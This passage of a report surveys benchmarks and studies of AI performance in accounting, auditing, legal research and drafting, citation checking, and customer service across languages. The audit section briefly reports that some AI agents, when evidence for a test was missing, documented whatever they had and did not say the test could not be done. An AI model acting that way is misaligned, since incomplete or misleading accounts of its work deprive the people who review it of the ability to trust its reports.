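With a budget of up to $50 per task, Fable 5 cost $32.36 on average, about what a median American bookkeeping clerk earns in 80 minutes. Muse Spark cost $5.25, or about 13 minutes of the clerk's pay, and scored within four points of Fable 5.

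Scores are higher on a broader mix of work. Woosung Chun, finance chief of the AI accounting software company DualEntry, describes a test of 19 models on 101 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 got 79.2 percent right, and the much older GPT-4 got 39.8 percent. Models that could explain accruals well often failed at bank reconciliation and the month-end close. Hapke, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the AI Hype* that general-purpose models scored at most 73 percent at the start of the year. They work for Digits, whose own accounting product beat all the models in their test.

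Both companies gain if customers conclude that a general chatbot is not good enough. Unlike most tests of this kind, however, the Digits test includes people. Digits' specialised system beat outsourced accountants, and general models were approaching them on basic tasks. To judge whether an error rate of 20 or 30 percent is too high, an employer also has to know how often the present bookkeeper is wrong.

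None of these three tests includes GPT-6 or the Claude models released since the summer, so today's best systems would probably score higher.

### Tax returns

A tax return leaves less room for opinion, because each line follows from the taxpayer's figures and the official instructions. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gives a model all the taxpayer's information and counts the return as correct only if every line it checks matches the right answer.

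Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested recent models on these returns, updated for tax year 2025. They compared models that filled in the returns themselves with models that wrote a program to do it. The table shows the share of returns that were entirely correct.

| How the model works | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in the return itself | 38% | 40% | 40% |
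| The same, with web search | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Writes a program in one pass | 95% | 52.5% | 55% |
| Writes a program, tests it and corrects it | 100% | 95% | 92.5% |

With web search, GPT-6 got 88.6 percent of individual lines right but only 66 percent of returns. Many lines depend on earlier ones, in chains of up to 30 steps. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, all 30 steps are right only 74 percent of the time. An older model, GPT-5.5, made most of its errors on the longer chains.

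In the bottom row, the model translates the tax forms and instructions into a program, runs it on sample returns and corrects it when the results are wrong. Han and colleagues then tested the finished program on different returns written by certified public accountants. The program does the arithmetic the same way for every taxpayer, so its mistakes are easier to find and fix than a model's occasional slips, but they can also affect far more people. GPT-5.5 got the refund line wrong in one of its programs for 2024, so every return with a refund was wrong.

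A program can score perfectly on the test and still mishandle some taxpayers, because the test returns exercised only about 73 percent of the branches in the tax rules and left out some unusual situations. Han and colleagues also checked 50 lines of Opus 5.5's program against a reference version and found seven that gave different results for some taxpayers. Opus was wrong in six of these. The reference version was wrong in the other, where it gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

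AI could therefore make tax software much cheaper to write. The US government spent at least $16 million and more than two years on Direct File, its own free filing system. But people with simple returns already use software. The test also supplies facts that a preparer often has to get by questioning a client, such as whether the spare room is really an office or whether a payment from a brother was a loan. According to Murray, the tools in Choi and Xie's study also left tax strategy largely untouched.

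### Audits

An auditor checks accounts that somebody else has prepared. She traces a recorded sale to the customer's order, the invoice and the shipping record, but a large company has too many sales to trace them all. DualEntry's *Will AI Replace Accountants?* gives the example of auditors who once checked 50 of 50,000 invoices, whereas software can now read every one.

If 100 of 50,000 invoices are false, a random sample of 50 has only a 9.5 percent chance of including any of them. Auditors improve the odds by picking large or suspicious items. If software reads all 50,000 and flags 95 of the false invoices, but also 1 percent of the genuine ones, somebody has to look into 594 invoices, of which 499 are fine. Testing everything can therefore create more work for auditors than the sample of 50 did.

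Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) show the cost of false alarms in *Priced, not passed*. They planted errors in the records of invented Brazilian companies, then priced each missed error at the legal penalty, in many cases adjusted for the chance that the tax authority would audit, and each false alarm at R$250 of professional time. With clean scans, a conventional program with fixed rules cost a company R$108 on average, against R$5,699 for the best AI agent. With badly degraded scans, the program still cost less, at R$4,937 against R$5,986.

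In a later round with 60 companies, adding an AI agent to the fixed rules found nine more real errors and raised 123 more false alarms. The combination cost slightly less on average than the rules alone, but the difference was too small to be sure of, and it cost more for 45 companies. A cheaper arrangement used AI only to read the scanned pages and used the rules for checking. Tests such as *FinBalance* (2026) leave out this reading step because they use clean text. Theodoro and Theodoro call their results exploratory, partly because one of their validity checks failed.

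Much audit work goes into workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record what they checked, the evidence and their conclusion. Huang, Babu and colleagues had eleven models complete 45 workpapers for six invented companies in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 met every point on the auditors' checklist in 69 percent of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 44 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 tried each workpaper eight times and got 44 percent of them right every time.

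Even the weakest model met 86 percent of the individual points, so a typical failed workpaper was nearly finished but had something wrong in it. Some agents checked a customer's payment against the client's own list of receipts instead of the bank statement, so the check was not independent. When the evidence for a test was missing, some agents documented whatever they had instead of reporting that they could not do the test.

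The agents typically took seven to twelve minutes per workpaper, while Huang and colleagues estimate that an auditor needs two to twelve hours. The auditor's time would cost about $80 to $480 at the median American accountant's pay, compared with $3.30 for an attempt by Opus 5.5. But because nobody knows in advance which workpapers are wrong, a person has to review all of them, and the agents' long, fragmentary notes made that harder. Almost half of finance professionals spend over 15 hours a week checking AI's output, according to figures from the software company Sage in *Is AI Cutting Accounting Jobs?*.

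AI can do part of the review too. When Huang and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 finished workpapers to correct, the share that passed rose from 29 to 62 percent. That would save a human reviewer time, but more than a third of the workpapers still had errors.

Checking more documents helps less with estimates. For example, a company has to estimate how much its customers will fail to pay next year, which its invoices can't show. AI can calculate a figure from past losses, but the auditor also has to decide whether past losses are still a good basis for predicting future ones. Managers may want a low estimate because it raises profit, so the auditor has to be willing to disagree with them. For public companies, a partner must take responsibility for the audit opinion.

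A check of every transaction can also miss fraud. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) used real company filings and enforcement cases to test whether models could recognise misleading explanations of profit. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models all struggled, though the test predates GPT-6. The figures in such cases may be consistent. For example, a company can raise its December sales by offering customers unusually long payment terms if they order early. The orders, invoices and shipping records will all match, but managers may tell investors that demand is growing when customers have only bought in December what they would have bought in January.

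## How well AI does legal work

Lawyers, like auditors, spend much of their time reading documents. Current AI models get most of the details right in legal reading, research and drafting, but they rarely finish a long assignment without leaving something out.

### Reading documents

In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, compared legal AI products with lawyers on seven tasks. The tasks included extracting facts from documents, summarising documents and marking changes to a contract (Legal Tech Monitor, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). AI did better than the lawyers on four of the seven (Intellek, *Legal AI in 2025*, 2025). The lawyers came from Cognia Law, an alternative legal service provider (Law360, *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*), so the comparison may not hold for specialists at a large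 firm.

A real assignment usually combines several of these tasks. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, has published a test made of such assignments. In one, the AI has to go through the contracts of a company being bought, find every clause that a change of owner would trigger, and write a report for the deal team. The test has 1,251 public assignments in 24 areas of law, with a median of seven source documents and a checklist of 57 points, according to *Parthenon Law* (2026). The AI passes an assignment only if it meets every point.

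Harvey keeps another 120 assignments private, so that models can't have seen them in training. In May 2026 the best model passed 7.1 percent of them, according to Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*. By 19 November the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 27.1 percent, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). Some of the rise came from Harvey removing 17 checklist points that nobody could meet, any one of which was enough to fail an assignment. Vals AI also improved the software that the models work in.

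Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 percent of the individual points. If it had missed points at random, it would have passed only about 12 percent of assignments with 57 points each (0.963⁵⁷). It passed more than twice that share, so its mistakes must cluster in the harder assignments. Neither Harvey nor Vals AI reports how lawyers score on these assignments, but many would probably miss at least one point out of 57 too.

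Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a rule to Harvey's test that an assignment gets no credit if it contains a hallucination that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. The leader is Astra for Law, the legal version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September (Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026)). The benchmark's scores are not comparable with Vals AI's.

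| Model | Points met | Misleading hallucinations per 100 assignments | Assignments passed | Cost per assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 3 | 20.8% | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 6 | 15.0% | $6.35 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 168 | 8.9% | $3.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 75 | 7.2% | $39.84 |

Muse Spark met more of the checklist items than Astra for Law, but a lawyer would have to find more than one misleading statement in a typical assignment. Astra for Law costs about what the median American lawyer earns in six minutes, so a firm's savings depend mainly on how long the software's work takes to review.

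### Finding the law

Suppose a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers through a financing company. The compressors fail, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt and stops honouring its warranty. The haulier wants to stop paying. A researcher has to find the Virginia statute that generally requires a business leasing this way to keep paying once it has accepted the goods, then check that this lease meets the statute's conditions. The lease meets one of them if the haulier received the financing company's purchase contract before signing the lease.

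*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 413 questions written by practising attorneys, each with a list of about nine things that a correct answer must contain. The models can search the web and a database of court decisions. An answer counts as fully right only if it contains everything on the list and cites real, relevant sources. The best of thirteen models, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4 percent of the available points but got only 42.9 percent of the questions fully right. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 55.8 percent on the part of the test used for the live ranking in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026).

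In about 41 percent of failures, the answer lacked at least one of the points the attorneys had weighted most heavily, such as the central conclusion. Models did worst at reconciling conflicting authorities. They also relied heavily on search. Without it, Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9 percent to 8.7 percent. Chen (2026) likewise found in *LegalCiteBench* that none of 21 models scored above 7 out of 100 when recalling case citations from memory.

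An earlier comparison seems to contradict these results. In October 2025, Vals AI put 200 research questions to lawyers, three legal AI products and ChatGPT. All four AI products beat the lawyers, and the products' average scores were within four points of each other (Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*). The lawyers took 25 minutes per question, while the slowest AI took less than five, according to Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine*.

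Most of the difference probably comes from how the answers were marked. The 2025 comparison (Vals AI's *VLAIR*) used a weighted scale with half the weight on accuracy, so an answer could score well with something missing. Models also score well on Drozdov and colleagues' questions if they get partial credit. A lawyer with 25 minutes leaves things out too, and Drozdov and colleagues did not test any lawyers on their questions. The three attorneys who graded the same AI answers for that study agreed with each other on only 83 percent of the individual points.

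I therefore take the 2025 result as fair evidence that AI can match an ordinary lawyer's quick answer, and the 2026 results as evidence that nobody should rely on an AI answer without reading it. The 2025 comparison was also incomplete, because several leading vendors stayed out and at least one took part but kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

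### Drafting and arguing

Drafting is harder to score than research because two good contracts can look quite different. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of two 2024 tools with 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. One tool was o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, a legal product from vLex that looks up legal sources and bases its answer on them.

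The students did six tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, including an email to a client, a legal memo, a contract and an analysis of a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Each student did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI, assigned at random, and the researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism (Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). The quality and time figures below come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), and the hallucination counts come from the study, as quoted in vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025).

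| | o1-preview | Vincent AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, on the four tasks that improved | +10% to +28% | +8% to +15% | – |
| Time, on the five tasks that got faster | −12% to −28% | −14% to −37% | – |
| Hallucinations in all the work submitted | 11 | 3 | 4 |

Both tools made the writing clearer and better organised, and o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. There was much less evidence that either tool improved accuracy. The students without AI made four errors that counted as hallucinations, so people working under time pressure also get sources wrong.

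Neither tool improved the students' work on the only contract in the trial, a non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements are fairly standard, so the students may have had little room to improve on the usual wording. One task is not enough to judge contract drafting, and the result might be different for a long, negotiated contract.

The published version of the study reports a productivity gain of 50 to 130 percent on five of the six tasks. A 37 percent cut in time lets someone do 59 percent more tasks in an hour, so the larger figures presumably also count the better quality. A firm that wanted the same documents as before would save less than these figures suggest, between 12 and 37 percent of the hours. That is a substantial saving, but the firm would still need people for the remaining work.

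Later models seem to help more. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made legal work much faster but improved its quality only slightly and inconsistently. In a newer trial with about 100 students, AI improved overall performance by nearly 60 percent, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. The trials used different tasks, so they do not establish a trend. The newer trial also tested whether AI weakens the skills it replaces. Students who had used AI early on did better even after they lost access to it, though using it to revise finished work carried risks (American Arbitration Association, *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*).

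In the 2024 tools trial, AI helped most with litigation, and persuasive letters were among the tasks with the largest productivity gains. These results are evidence about written advocacy, but a courtroom lawyer also answers unexpected questions from the judge, drops an argument that is going badly and tells a client to settle. Tests with a fixed answer key can't measure these skills well, and Drozdov and colleagues deliberately left out strategy, negotiation and advice to clients. If courts decide more cases on written submissions, as Richard Susskind expects, the part of advocacy that AI does well will make up more of the job.

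### What checking costs

A Stanford study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, although the companies had advertised them as avoiding the problem. Those products are now more than two years old.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting requests to eight general models that had each been the free default in ChatGPT. About 25 percent of the GPT-3.5 models' citations were to cases that did not exist or had a different name. The rate fell to 1.2 percent with a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The rise may be partly because newer models cite more cases, and more obscure ones.

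In some places, AI models now misuse real legal rules more often than they invent them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) checked 5,140 citations of Colombian legal rules by 15 models. Of these, 45 percent were to real rules that did not support the model's claim, and 1.6 percent were to rules that do not exist. GPT-5.4 was right 90 percent of the time and the weakest model 23 percent.

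Even a low error rate leaves a lot of checking. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases and each citation is right with probability 0.97. If the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.97^{30}\approx 0.40$$

If an AI drafts a brief that cites 30 cases and gets about one citation wrong on average, the lawyer has to read all 30 cases because she doesn't know where the error is. For a 95 percent chance of a brief with no wrong citations, the AI could get only about one citation in 600 wrong.

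The time spent checking citations limits how much time better drafting can save. Suppose a brief takes 12 hours by hand. With AI, the lawyer spends one hour revising the draft and three hours checking its 30 citations, at six minutes each, so she finishes in four hours. If the next model writes so well that she has nothing to revise, she saves only one more hour, because she still has to check the citations.

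Software can now do some of that checking. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a program that extracts the citations from up to about fifty pages of text, matches them to real court opinions and flags the invalid ones (Free Law Project, *Citation Lookup API* (2024)). The program would have caught the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. Since May 2026, Claude and other AI agents have been able to search the organisation's database, CourtListener, and check citations against it (O'Diah, *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* (2026)).

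Checking that a cited case exists doesn't show whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered genuine citations in court opinions and legal briefs and asked AI models to judge them. The models nearly always detected the error when he substituted an unrelated case. When he changed only the page number, so that the citation pointed to another part of the same opinion, they caught between 37 and 61 percent of the errors in court opinions. They tended to accept any page on the right topic.

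The next table applies the results for one of these models, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, to the brief with 30 citations. The lawyer reads only the citations the software flags and corrects every error among them. Since the software also flags 13 percent of good citations, she reads four or five cases instead of 30, which takes less than half an hour.

| If the errors in the draft are | Share the software catches | Chance that the corrected brief has no errors |
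|---|---|---|
| Unrelated cases | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Wrong cases on a related subject | 90.3% | 92% |
| Right cases, wrong pages | 59.8% | 69% |

Whether a firm can skip the full reading therefore depends on which mistakes its AI makes. A wrong page number is often harmless, but a wrong account of what the court decided is not. Software can catch the second kind of mistake only if it has the same skill of comparing a claim with the text.

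Software that can search does better at this, but it also raises false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and let AI agents look up the cases. GPT-5 found 84 percent of the errors, including 83 percent of the misstated decisions, but almost 60 percent of the passages it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.8, running in a different program, was correct in about three quarters of its flags but found only 63 percent of the errors. Half of the test excerpts contained a planted error. Errors are much rarer in a careful lawyer's brief, so a larger share of the flags would be false in practice.

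Some of these failures come from missing information in the sources, not from the models. Official page numbers are often available only in expensive commercial databases, and a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. The agents also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, which were all filed before 2022.

Anyone who runs automatic checks can now catch invented cases easily. This may partly explain why Charlotin's count of court decisions about such cases fell during 2026, although Liu and colleagues had expected the problem to keep growing. For the subtler errors, the software shows a lawyer where to look first, but she still has to read the rest if a mistake could get her fined or lose her client the case.

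### People without a lawyer

People who represent themselves get the same AI drafts but have no lawyer to check them. They usually can't pay for a commercial legal database either, and may not know that AI can make up cases. According to Liu and colleagues, the share of AI hallucinations in court that comes from people without lawyers has risen every year.

AI may be worst at answering the legal questions of people who have no lawyer. In Vals AI's ranking, the average model got 49 percent of health law questions fully right, but only 16 percent of those on family law, where many people go without a lawyer. The best model got 45 percent in family law, though on only 22 questions. Those questions came from attorneys, who know which facts matter. A father who asks a chatbot whether he can move abroad with his daughter may not mention the custody order that decides the answer, whereas a lawyer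 would ask about it.

LawNext's *Legal Research for Everyone* (2026) argues that the link between Claude and CourtListener may matter more for the public than for law firms, because anyone with a legal problem can now get answers based on real court decisions. The link reduces the risk of invented cases, but users still depend on the model to read real cases correctly.

There is little evidence on how people who use AI to represent themselves fare in court. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined US federal civil cases and found that more people represented themselves after generative AI became publicly available, but their results did not improve. First-time filers accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase. The increase was not concentrated among people whose fees the court had waived because they were poor, so AI does not seem to have mainly reached those with the greatest unmet need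 for legal help.

An unchanged success rate doesn't prove that AI gave no help. Suppose 100 people used to sue without a lawyer and ten won. AI helps three more of them win, but it also encourages 50 others with weaker claims to sue, and two of those win. The success rate is still 10 percent, at 15 out of 150, even though AI helped three of the original group. The study can't easily separate the two effects, but it is evidence against the hope that people without lawyers mainly lacked a well-written complaint.

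The extra cases also make work for others. When filers don't check their citations, the opposing lawyer, the judge and the judge's clerks have to, and Liu and colleagues suggest that clerks may take on a larger role as a result. Nippon Life had to deal with more than 60 filings that it says ChatGPT wrote for one woman. Free legal help from AI can therefore create paid work for opposing lawyers.

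## Service at night and in other languages

Many people who ask a chatbot a legal question had no lawyer, so no lawyer loses a fee when they do. Similarly, an AI customer support agent that answers at three in the morning or in Vietnamese replaces a representative only if the company was paying one to do that work. Otherwise, it serves customers who would have waited or gone without help.

### When nobody is on duty

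A company can cut its night shift once an AI agent settles most of the cases that come in at night. If the office closes at night, the effect on jobs is less obvious. The agent may reduce the day shift's work by helping customers who would otherwise try again in the morning.

Suppose 250 requests arrive while an office is closed. Before AI, 100 of those customers give up and 150 wait for the day shift. An AI agent then settles 60 percent of the 250 and passes the other 100 to the day shift. The company now serves 100 more customers, but the day shift has 50 fewer cases. If *N* requests arrive at night, a share *g* of customers used to give up, and the AI settles a share *s*, the day shift's caseload changes by

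$$N(1-s)-N(1-g)=N(g-s)$$

AI service at night therefore reduces the day shift's work if it settles a larger share of requests than customers used to abandon, and adds to that work if it settles a smaller share.

Companies rarely publish either share. Some figures exist for law firms, because businesses that sell phone services test how firms handle intake, the first conversation with a possible client. For ClaireAI's *The 2026 Legal Intake Benchmark Report* (2026), callers phoned 1,000 American personal injury firms after 5 pm, and 41 percent of the firms never answered. Only 3 percent had any automated intake. According to the report, 80 percent of callers who reach voicemail never call back. If so, an AI receptionist would take little work from the staff who arrive the next morning, and it could bring the firm's lawyers more cases. At firms that answer in the evening, it could replace a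 receptionist or an outside answering service.

ClaireAI sells AI intake, so it gains if the problem looks large. But firms miss calls at other times too. In 2024 Clio, which makes software for law firms, had people pose as clients. Of 1,000 firms contacted by email, 67 percent did not reply, according to Above the Law. According to Answering Legal, 40 percent of the 500 firms contacted by phone picked up, down from 56 percent in 2019. A quarter of those that missed the call rang back, so about 225 firms never spoke to the caller.

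A firm that starts answering these calls may mostly win clients from other firms. In a survey quoted in CallRail's *Stop losing cases to missed calls*, 81 percent of law firms said they had lost clients by responding slowly, and many of those clients presumably hired another lawyer. The profession gains work only from people who would otherwise have stopped looking for a lawyer. Somebody with a serious injury will probably keep calling, while a tenant arguing over a $600 deposit may give up.

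Some callers may also hang up on a machine. LEX Reception (2026) commissioned a survey of 6,000 people and reports that they strongly and increasingly prefer to speak to a real person when they call a law firm. The company sells the services of human receptionists, so its commercial interest is the opposite of ClaireAI's.

Tax questions are different because most people who have to file a return can't just give up. American returns are due in mid-April, and many people work on them in the evening, when their accountant's office is closed. If a client can't find out at 9 pm which form she needs, she will usually ask the next day. An AI agent that answers her at night mostly replaces work the firm would have done later. In the busiest weeks, that may reduce overtime or the number of seasonal staff without eliminating any night jobs.

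### What an answer is worth

In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of using AI to answer customers who would otherwise get no service. They studied a large online retailer that sells across borders in about 20 languages. Its few representatives mainly handled problems after a sale, so shoppers who asked about the retailer's own products before buying got an automatic message that no service was available. In September and October 2023, the retailer gave a randomly chosen two thirds of 44,614 such shoppers a chatbot that answered at any hour in any of the retailer's languages.

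Shoppers with the chatbot spent 16.3 percent more on average. The share who bought something rose from about 6.0 to 7.3 percent, while the average purchase did not measurably change. Shoppers with the chatbot also did not return more products, which suggests it did not mislead people into buying. The gain is measured across all hours and languages together, so it doesn't show how much night service was worth on its own. One of the researchers worked for the retailer and two others had consulted for it.

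This chatbot did not replace any workers. In a further experiment, the retailer let it pass difficult questions to representatives, and sales were 25 percent higher than with no service. That arrangement creates work for people. But Fang and colleagues also found that the chatbot alone served shoppers about as well as representatives did. A company that first uses AI to fill a gap in service can later use it where it already has staff, although disputed refunds are harder to handle than questions about shoe sizes.

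### How much worse AI is in other languages

Developers have far more English text than Lao or Khmer text to train language models on. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on AI agents by translating 699 tasks, such as ordering food and planning trips, into up to 23 languages. It grouped the languages by how much material AI developers have for them. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 51.3 percent of tasks in the best-resourced group, which includes English, Spanish and Arabic, and 44.8 percent in the least-resourced group, which includes Lao, Tamil and Kazakh. The other four models scored 5.7 to 9.5 percentage points lower in the least-resourced group than in the best-resourced one.

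Some of the gap may come from the test, because the translations into the less-resourced languages were slightly worse. Yano and colleagues similarly found the conversations in machine-translated versions of τ-bench unnatural. But Kuang and colleagues also found that agents working in Thai and Tamil more often misused tools or got stuck repeating the same steps, and in Tamil they sometimes gave a tool its instructions in the wrong language.

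AI service also costs more in less-resourced languages. Models process text in short pieces called tokens, and AI companies usually charge by the token. On one set of tasks, AI agents used 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens in these languages as in English. Even if the computing cost doubled, it would usually be small compared with a representative's wages, so the higher error rate matters more.

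Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, found that AI agents served customers in other languages better when the company's rules and other materials stayed in English. They tested three models on customer service tasks in Mandarin and four Southeast Asian languages. The models succeeded on 62 percent of tasks when everything was in English and on 61 percent when only the conversation was in the customer's language. When the rules, tool descriptions and records were in that language too, success fell to 51 percent on average and 45 percent in Thai. A multinational with English manuals can therefore add languages without translating them, while a Thai company whose rules have always been in Thai may get worse results from the same model. The three models were not the strongest available, so the gap may be smaller with better ones.

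#### Names on the phone

The differences between languages are much larger on the phone. For *mu-bench*, Li and Ray (2026) had native speakers call an AI banking agent, posing as invented customers, then ran the recordings through commercial speech-recognition programs. The table shows how often three of these programs made a serious error, defined as one that changed the caller's meaning or got any part of a name, number or code wrong.

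| Language | Google Chirp-3 | Microsoft Azure Speech | Deepgram Nova-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (US) | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 7.3% | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Turkish | 9.5% | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| Vietnamese | 6.7% | 22.1% | 50.8% |
| Mandarin | 32.9% | 31.2% | 52.7% |

A company that tested the three programs only on English calls would see almost no difference between them, and could then choose one that mistranscribes half of what its Vietnamese customers say. These figures are for complete recordings. When Google's program transcribed speech as it arrived, as on a live call, its average error rate across the five languages rose from 11.9 to 16.3 percent.

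Names and numbers cause much of the trouble. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 4,500 simulated customer calls in six languages. Agents completed nearly as many tasks in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi as in English, but 8.4 percentage points fewer in Mandarin and 14.7 fewer in Korean. Many of the failures happened when the agent tried to look up the caller. Koreans give their family name first, and agents often entered it as the first name. The search then found no customer, so the agent couldn't go on to the refund or the new booking. GPT and Gemini agents found the right record in 81 to 85 percent of calls in English and 26 to 56 percent in Korean.

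Models working by text completed 82 percent of the same Korean tasks, while the voice agents completed 41 percent. The text models were not the ones used in the voice agents, so speech alone may not account for the whole gap. Still, companies will probably be able to automate Korean chat well before Korean phone calls.

Accents cause similar problems within a single language. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) tested twelve freely available speech-recognition models on role-played calls in 14 English accents. On average, the models got 6.2 percent of words wrong for Australian speakers, 7.1 percent for speakers of general American English, 13.9 percent for Indian speakers and 14.8 percent for Singaporeans. A company's English-language AI service can therefore work much worse for customers with some accents than for others.

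### Legal and tax terms

A fluent translation can contain a serious mistake that its reader has no reason to suspect. A woman seeking asylum in the United States described abuse by "mi jefe", which literally means "my boss" but can also mean "my father" colloquially. AI translated it as "my boss", which made domestic violence look like abuse at work, and the authorities at first denied her claim. She won only after human translators corrected the text, according to Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*.

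Absurd translation errors are safer than plausible ones because readers notice them. Stanford Law School describes examples collected by Cristina Llop, including "due date" translated as the date of a birth. Llop also found "warrant" translated as "court order". A reader who sees "court order" may think she has time to reply, when the police can already arrest her.

A tax term can mislead even when the translation is correct. Suppose a woman from Madrid who now lives in Texas asks a chatbot in Spanish about a $2,000 expense, and it tells her she can claim a "deducción". In the Spanish tax system, a "deducción" comes off the tax itself, so she expects to pay $2,000 less. An American deduction comes off the income that is taxed, so at a 12 percent rate she saves $240. A bilingual accountant would probably notice the misunderstanding when the client mentioned the figure she expected.

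A chatbot may also apply another country's law. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven models 60 questions about matters such as taxes and unemployment insurance without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models applied American rules in 74.5 percent of their replies to English questions and Chinese rules in 53.3 percent of their replies to Chinese ones. A Chinese speaker in California or an English speaker in Toronto could therefore get a fluent answer about the wrong tax system.

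Asking in English does not make the answers reliable if the model has little information about the country's law. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations? (2026)* tested three models on European and Saudi data protection law, in English and Arabic. The language of the question made no consistent difference. The models were right 89 to 93 percent of the time on the European law, but only 29 to 46 percent on the Saudi law.

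The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) advises American courts never to use machine translation in proceedings, but it accepts machine drafts of documents if professional translators review them. This advice protects interpreters' work only where courts provide interpreters. CRLA's *Language Access Advocates' Comments* (2026) describes a Los Angeles eviction case in which a judicial officer refused to wait for a Spanish interpreter because it would be an inefficient use of resources. Translation software would not have replaced an interpreter in that case, though it might have misled the tenant.

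### Translation for representatives

Live translation is simplest in a chat, where the software handles only text. A phone call needs more steps. One program writes down what the customer says, another translates it, and a third reads the translation aloud, so if the first program gets a name wrong, the other two repeat the error. Phone networks may soon offer live translation themselves. Daws (2026) reports in *Vodafone tests live network AI translation with Ericsson* that the two companies have tested it in ordinary calls in five European languages.

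The retailer that Fang and colleagues studied also tried translation in its after-sale service. Representatives in the Philippines had been answering in English even when customers spoke another language, because hiring native speakers in each market cost about three times as much. In October 2023, the retailer added live translation to a randomly chosen share of about 200,000 such conversations. Customer satisfaction rose by 5.2 percent, according to the company's own analysts, but the figure has no accompanying measure of uncertainty.

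Translation software made the Filipino representatives more useful and displaced none of them. A company that employs native speakers could use the same software to move their jobs to the Philippines. Even if translation doubled the length of every chat, the work would still cost a third less there.

The protection for Filipino representatives may not last, because a model that can translate Polish well can usually also answer in Polish. Live translation helps a representative keep her job only while some cases still need a person. If the AI agent had failed to settle the Portuguese complaint at the start of this report, translation would have let whoever was on duty take over. The company would have a stronger reason to keep one person working at night and less reason to employ a Portuguese speaker during the day.

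Companies such as Sanas sell software that changes a representative's accent as she talks, for instance from Indian to American, while keeping her words and much of her voice. It might reduce misunderstandings and make it easier for American companies to send calls abroad, but there is little independent evidence that it does either. The gain in fluency that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found was in written chat, where customers couldn't hear an accent.

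### Bilingual staff and their pay

Translation tools began to affect language jobs before ChatGPT. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, compared American local labour markets after Google Translate became a phone app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) puts the estimated loss at about 28,000 jobs. Most of these were jobs that were never created, rather than dismissals.

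Where machine translation was common, employers hiring for other occupations also posted significantly fewer jobs that required Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, according to a Convoco essay on the research. The essay lists customer service among the fields that used to value these skills, but gives no separate figure for customer service representatives.

*AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement (2023)*, from the labour-data company Lightcast, was more hopeful, finding that translation apps had not reduced job postings for language professionals. Both findings can be right, because total demand for translation may have grown while places that used the app heavily fell behind the rest. The outlook has since worsened. Translators' pay relative to the average began to fall around 2010, and their numbers have dropped more recently, according to the Financial Times'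 *How AI has de-skilled translation*.

Some interpreters use the same technology as an aid. *Built to assist, not replace* (Antonyan, 2026) describes Intercall, a tool used by more than 3,000 interpreters. It shows them a live transcript and translation so that they don't miss names, numbers and terms. Voice agents often get these details wrong, so an interpreter with such a tool may stay more reliable than software alone for some time.

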